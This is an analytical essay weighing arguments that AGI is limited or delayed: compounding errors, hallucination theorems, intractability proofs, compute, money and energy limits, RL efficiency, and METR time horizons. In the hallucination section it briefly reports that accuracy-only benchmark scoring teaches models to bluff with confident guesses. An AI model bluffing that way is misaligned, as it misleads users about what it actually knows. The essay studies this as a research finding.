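If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, its chance of making no errors is about 37% over 100 steps and about one in 23,000 over 1,000 steps. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes the description of such models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes" to LeCun and colleagues.

If the model, or the harness around it, catches and repairs 95% of the mistakes before they do any damage, the effective error rate falls to 0.05%. The chance of 100 good steps then rises to 0.9995^100, or about 95%. The chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but it takes about 20 times as many steps to fall by the same amount.

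If the model can also repair old mistakes, its chance of success need not fall to zero. Dziri and colleagues prove in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that if a process goes wrong with probability at least e at each step and recovers with probability at most c, its long-run chance of being right is at most c/(c + e). They had lucky recoveries in mind, so c would be tiny and the bound close to zero. But a model that rereads its work could have a much larger c. If c is 19% and e is 1%, the bound is 95%, even for arbitrarily long tasks.

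The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how much error correction matters. It has 17 million lines, so a model that never corrected its mistakes would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting them all right. Claude doesn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) spells out. Suppose a model never errs on half of its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step jobs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens determine whether a long text stays coherent, and that the rest carry little risk. If only ten tokens in 100 carry any risk, the chance of success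 is 90% when each has a 1% risk of error, but 35% when each has a 10% risk. This reply therefore works only if the key tokens are fairly safe as well as few.

Dependence between steps can also raise the error rate. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), past mistakes raise the risk of new ones, so the error rate at step t is roughly e(1 + k)^(t−1), where k measures the strength of this effect. With e = 1% and k = 2%, the rate reaches about 7% by step 100. The paper does not estimate k from data. The arithmetic study suggests one way this could happen. After writing some wrong digits, a language model may predict how a wrong answer would continue.

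LeCun's argument therefore has force for tasks where nobody can detect a mistake until much later. It is weak for programming and formal mathematics, where checks are quick. The growth in METR's time horizons is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on length.

### What "inevitable" means for hallucination

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a simplified world in which every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s), and some computer program can calculate f. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

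The proof uses diagonalization, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to each question, written f(s), so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question sᵢ is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, each model is wrong infinitely often.

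The proof depends on choosing the facts after the models. The theorem shows that for any model there is some possible set of facts it would get wrong, but not that the facts of our world are like that or that the errors would be common. A model that correctly answered every question of up to a million words, and failed on all longer ones, would be wrong infinitely often without anyone noticing. Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but argue for the position in their title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

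*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside help, such as document retrieval and human supervision. The advice is good, but the theorem is a weak reason for it. The same proof applies to a model combined with a fixed database, because the combination is still a computable function.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives a more useful account because it connects errors to the training data. In its main example, a model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, so it can learn the birthday only if the date appeared in training. By a statistical rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained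 model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

The important words are "always answers". A model can say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of an answer then expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so training toward such scores teaches it to bluff. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With confidence p, the expected score from answering is

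p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is less than 75% sure does better to abstain.

Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, because f(s) is the only acceptable output. Kalai and colleagues don't, so by their definition a system that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise abstained would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a language model. In practice, developers have to give up some good answers to avoid bad ones, and neither theorem puts a fixed limit on how many. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's test, which suggests that there is still a lot of room to improve.

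### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

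Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors a person might show in that situation. If B contains 100 behaviors and B_s contains five of them, a program that acts at random will do something a person might do 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), and the method only has to find such a program some of the time.

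Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with n that realistic cases would take an astronomical amount of it. Like most such results, this one assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. The argument then runs by contradiction:

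1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Feed it the samples from Hirahara's puzzle as if they were human behavior.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.

This would solve the puzzle quickly, so the fast method can't exist.

The problem is in the second step, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The puzzle's data can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including cryptographic patterns designed to be hard to learn. A method that works on human behavior may fail on those patterns, in which case there is no contradiction. He adds that if "human-like intelligence" were replaced with "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet",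 the same proof would show that a task neural networks learned years ago is intractable. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. It seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow very complicated procedures with pen and paper, so human behavior may include some of the hard patterns. But if the data include what people write down along the way, the procedures become easier to learn, and if the data leave it out, the problem is no longer a natural one. He argues that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, without claiming to have proved that it is learnable.

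Pretraining gives another reason for doubt. Language models already do far better than chance when the situation is a passage of text and the behavior is the next word a person wrote. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is a small part of human behavior, and that their result concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. Still, their theorem is supposed to cover any substantial part of cognition, including language. The theorem is also about resembling people, but a chess engine can beat every human player without playing like one, and most definitions of AGI are about matching what people can do.

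### Information missing from the prompt

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling from what the prompt leaves out. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces it. The ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

A model sees only the prompt, and no processing can add information about what the user wants, so no model can exceed R*, the share of the uncertainty about the user's intent that the prompt resolves. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "the usual place", which could be any of 16 restaurants, all equally likely, so there are four bits of uncertainty. If the user also mentions Italian food, and only four of the restaurants are Italian, the prompt supplies two of the four bits and R* is 50%. The best possible guess is still right only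 25% of the time, so R* is not a success rate.

Majumdar calls the part of the gap that more information (such as the user's answer to a question) could close "resolvable", and the rest "subjective", because it depends on taste or on the reader. Arithmetic has neither kind of gap. Medical diagnosis has a resolvable gap, since more tests can help, while creative writing has a subjective one that no prompt can remove. He finds that top scores on most writing benchmarks have bunched well below the maximum, whereas the mathematics benchmarks with bunched scores are nearly solved. This fits his theory, but he measures bunching by comparing the best score with the fifth best, so five similar models could have bunched scores without being near a permanent limit.

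His second result concerns long outputs. If the probability of an unacceptable error is at least ε at each step, the chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is at most e^(−εL), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With ε = 1% and L = 100, this is 37%, which matches LeCun's figure largely because Majumdar also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. He shows that a checker who corrects the text along the way slows the decay. He argues that this works for code but not for poetry, where the quality of a line depends on lines still to come, although a poet or a model can revise a finished draft.

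Majumdar also attributes E, the irreducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula, to information missing from the prompt. This missing information limits how well anything can predict text, but that limit is hardly a low ceiling on intelligence. A model that reached it would predict the writing of experts as well as the prompt allows.

### Whether the same arguments would rule out human intelligence

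People also make mistakes at a steady rate, and an author who never revised would rarely finish a sound book. If LeCun's formula ruled out long projects, it would rule them out for people too. The formula still implies that long projects need checks, which is a serious constraint in work such as business strategy, where a bad decision may take years to become apparent.

The hallucination theorem also applies to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their thinking. Exempting them requires something like the physicist Roger Penrose's view that human thought goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. Otherwise, there is a set of facts about which each of us would be wrong infinitely often, and nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. The birthday argument also applies to people, but most people will admit that they don't know a stranger's birthday.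 Developers still have to get models to admit ignorance reliably without making them refuse to answer too often.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is a form of computation, so children pose a problem for their argument. A child learns to behave like the people around her from a limited number of examples, which she couldn't do if learning human behavior were intractable for every possible learner. The natural explanation is that human behavior is highly structured and her brain is predisposed to learn that structure, but a machine could also be built with such a predisposition.

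Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a similar argument about evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce creatures that use language, then either their appearance on Earth was an extremely unlikely accident or P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the accident. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, which never had to imitate a set of recorded human behavior. But AI developers don't have to restrict themselves to imitation either, and they already go beyond it with reinforcement learning. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to calling AGI inevitable, because nobody has proved that any particular method will find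 it in a reasonable time.

Majumdar's ceiling also applies to people. A temporary assistant given the same request for "the usual place" can't do better than a model, but one who has worked for the same employer for ten years can, because she knows which restaurant it is. The employer could give the model that information by writing the name down.

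## The argument that compute, data and money will run short

No known theorem rules out building AGI with today's methods, but it could still cost more than anyone will pay. Some skeptics accept that scaling works but point out that AI companies have had to multiply the inputs to training every year just to keep progress steady. They expect a slowdown around 2030, when the companies can no longer increase those inputs as quickly.

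### Why steady gains need exponential inputs

The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the inputs again. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two more such jumps would take about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

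Companies have so far kept increasing the compute used to train the largest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has grown about fivefold a year and would be roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if that continued. Part of the growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, that they will reach nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than nine months don't make economic sense. If everything else kept growing as before, compute growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

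*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Someone who accepts this can still think AGI by 2029 is fairly likely, but if it hasn't arrived by then, they should expect the chance of it arriving in any given year to fall.

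### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned investment for the year at $720–740 billion. Most of the quarter's spending went to chips and data centers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google, Meta and Amazon were together $45.2 billion short in the quarter after paying for investment, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

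Investors have noticed, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America still expects spending to rise to as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027. That would be a rise of about 60% if the estimate covers the same four companies.

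The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Once they can no longer expand their share, growing their compute fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its investment annually. Investment that doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. But it doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add new and better chips every year.

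There is good evidence that the money won't run out immediately. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure while earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that project. Suppliers agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on most of that debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. The analysis came out in August, before the October sell-off, so lenders may have become more cautious since then.

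Revenue has also grown very fast. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that within six years either revenue growth will slow, which would make exponentially growing investment hard to justify, or AI will already have transformed the economy. A shortage of money is therefore a weak reason to expect a slowdown in 2027, but a much better reason to expect one in the early 2030s.

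### Electricity, chips and memory

Power stations and chip factories take time to build, even when companies have plenty of money. In the 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI's forecasters expected electricity to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. They still thought companies could increase the compute used in training runs roughly 10,000-fold by 2030, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

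AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about threefold a year, and the company forecasts a figure in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. Power hasn't yet stopped companies from building huge sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

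Growth in chip supply has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Long-range forecasts are very uncertain. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that the chips available for a single training run in 2030 would be equivalent to between 20 million and 400 million Nvidia H100s.

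Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The increase could mean that memory is getting scarce or that designers are putting more of it on each chip. Although supply is tight compared with demand, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier agents at once.

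Time is the most general physical limit. A company can buy chips in about six months, but a data center usually takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying it. Investors usually want to see returns from one project before they fund a much larger one, so the delays accumulate. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips slips from about 2030 to 2035. Companies can sometimes build data centers much faster, as xAI did with Colossus in 122 days, but a chip factory is much harder to rush.

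### Human-written text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would hold about 50% more by 2030. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 11 trillion words. The best way to use more compute is to increase model size and data together, so the amount of text should grow roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows 3,000-fold, a developer would need about 55 times as much text as Meta used, or some 600 trillion words. That would be most of the text on the web in 2030, including a great deal that isn't worth learning from.

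Images, video and audio could perhaps triple the supply of training data. Developers can also reuse text or have models write more of it. Reinforcement learning (RL) looks like an even better solution to a data shortage, because the model learns from attempts it generates itself.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord thinks RL is an extremely inefficient way to learn. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates how much information a model can gain from each token. In pretraining, each token can provide up to 16 bits of information at first, and about three once the model has become good at guessing. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

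H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 99%, so making a fairly reliable model even more reliable is especially slow. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half may require a million tokens. The model then learns at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining.

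These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and Ord qualifies the conclusions he draws from them. Developers can give partial credit, which conveys more information than pass or fail. One bit about whether a program works may also be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. And a constant disadvantage would mean RL needs more compute, but it wouldn't make the returns diminish any faster. They would diminish faster if each token yielded less information as training went on, which is plausible because the attempts get longer.

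Ord's estimate of how much more compute RL needs relies on separate evidence, mostly from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3:

1. On a mathematics competition, giving o1 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
2. Giving it 100 times as much RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much, or twice as many factors of ten.
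3. Two earlier studies found that it takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation at answer time to match the benefit of 100 times as much training, which is about one GPT-sized step.
4. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does, the same step takes about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

Scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's data center with five new data centers of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025 he expected perhaps another jump or two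 in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains from RL ended.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The third step also looks weak, since one of the two studies behind it was about board games.

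If better algorithms have doubled the slope of RL scaling, a GPT-sized step takes 1,000 times as much RL compute, instead of a million times as much. If RL and pretraining start with equal compute, that step multiplies the total by about 500, which would take nearly four years if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's reply therefore makes the next step feasible, but it would still require a large increase in compute.

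Ord also worries that RL mostly helps by teaching models to think for longer, which makes every use of them more expensive. Epoch AI largely agrees but expects the expense to be temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and five million that December, at about a third of the cost. The price of a given ability seems to fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a job that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. This is a good answer to the worry that advanced AI will stay too expensive to use, but a company trying to reach a new level of ability still has to pay the full price first.

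### What a compute slowdown would do

Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. "Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the new pace as a share of the old one is

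log(1.4 × 3) / log(5 × 3) = 0.53

and progress per year roughly halves.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The threefold gain from algorithms comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites. The 1.4-fold annual growth is the pace of Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts at 32-fold per decade. This figure assumes that spending on training stops growing and only the chips improve.

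The figure for algorithms is by far the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability with different amounts of compute and gets estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method "quite unreliable". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add another threefold a year.

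| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute growth before | Effective compute growth after | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 2.8× | 45% |
| 3× | 15× | 4.2× | 53% |
| 6× | 30× | 8.4× | 63% |
| 10× | 50× | 14× | 67% |
| 400× | 2,000× | 560× | 83% |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a shortage of chips matters. But the table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate despite the shortage, and researchers need compute to find and test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the opposite extreme, in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. In the example above, progress would fall to log 1.4 / log 5, or about a fifth of its former pace, whichever estimate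 of algorithmic progress is right.

Using OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, not in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Reaching 80% success on them would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. They tested one part of their forecasting model on two families of language models and found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of time horizon, with some flattening at the top.

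*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason to doubt that algorithms would make up the difference. An earlier estimate put algorithmic gains at 22,000-fold over a decade, but the paper finds that at small scales they may have been only 20-fold. Many of the best ideas helped mainly because training runs kept growing. The effect of a slowdown probably lies between the halving in the simple example and the drop to a fifth, unless AI can speed up its own research without more chips, which Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption in their model.

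### The acceleration since 2024

AI progress has sped up so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability, fitting each to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: Epoch AI's index of overall capability, METR's time horizons, and a combined index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines fitted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

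The cause is harder to isolate, because developers began using more RL, longer reasoning and more computation at answer time within a few months. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks on which companies have concentrated their RL training. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend much beyond programming and mathematics. This fits Ord's suspicion that RL improves the skills developers train more than general ability.

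The acceleration is evidence against the view that progress would slow as soon as pretraining became harder to scale. Developers found another way to use compute, and they may do so again. But the acceleration can't refute the argument about 2030, because the inputs were still growing rapidly. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. RL also started from almost nothing, so it could grow much faster than total spending for a while, but no input can do that indefinitely.

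For now, the acceleration only delays the point at which the argument would apply. The argument would be wrong if capabilities kept improving at today's pace for several years after compute growth had fallen sharply, and it would no longer matter if revenue from AI were enough to keep the inputs growing or if AGI arrived before that growth slowed.

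## The gap between test scores and finished work

The acceleration since 2024 appears in test scores, but employers pay for finished work. METR's time horizon is meant to connect the two by expressing an AI's ability as an amount of human labor. Whether it succeeds is now one of the main disagreements between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, about 230 in the version it used for most of 2026. The longer ones come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each of these tasks. Experts estimate how long a person would need for the rest. An AI agent then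 attempts every task several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

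A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The tasks come from so few fields that the result doesn't show that an agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. The people METR times are also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

### What two horizons reveal about reliability

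Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

If errors compound as in LeCun's argument, with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute, the chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The ratio of the two horizons doesn't depend on λ:

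80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its measured 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes. Conversely, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks, and succeeded more often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

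A likely explanation is that success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 would complete could get far better than 50% reliability, but without that knowledge would have to check everything.

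However, some of the discrepancy comes from the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. The fit behind the 27-minute figure also contained a mistake that flattened the curve a little more. METR corrected it in March 2026. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves reduce 50% horizons by up to 35% and increase 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. A constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 61 minutes, so the discrepancy would nearly disappear.

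Neither horizon is much help to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability. The available data can't establish a horizon at 99% success. A constant failure rate would give Opus 4.5 about four minutes, while METR's curve would give it about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects these horizons to grow at a similar pace to the others, which is a reasonable but untested guess.

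### Why METR needed longer tasks

A curve fit can reliably estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed too few. Its estimated horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

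There were too few long tasks, and their lengths were too uncertain, to measure long time horizons reliably. Only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, with this kind of curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend.

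These problems make the last few points on the old chart poor evidence that progress sped up in early 2026. They cast much less doubt on the longer trend, which covers models with horizons from a few seconds to several hours and held up when the tasks and software changed. Under the January 2026 version, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a larger set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. So the trend hasn't slowed on work with a checkable answer.

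### Ramez Naam's case from company data

Work inside a company is rarely as tidy as METR's tasks. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's list of the differences: every task is scored automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion needs evidence from real work, because scores on an artificial benchmark can still correlate with performance on real work.

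In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures came from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools.

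Naam compares these figures with what the benchmark trend predicts. The prediction relies on a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points gained on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The predicted horizon is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

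The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) make a rough check possible. From March to October, agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If each rate applies to the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
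|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value for 80% success agrees with Naam's. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve based on two points is uncertain, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, and perhaps only slightly more reliable on short ones.

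Part of the gap in levels comes from measuring time in two ways. METR's task lengths reflect how long the work takes people new to the project, whereas a company's estimates may reflect people who know its systems well. Naam acknowledges this and says the difference could be as much as tenfold. Dividing by ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold, which METR's trend would close in seven or eight months. He replies that progress on real tasks isn't following METR's trend, so the growth rates matter more than the levels.

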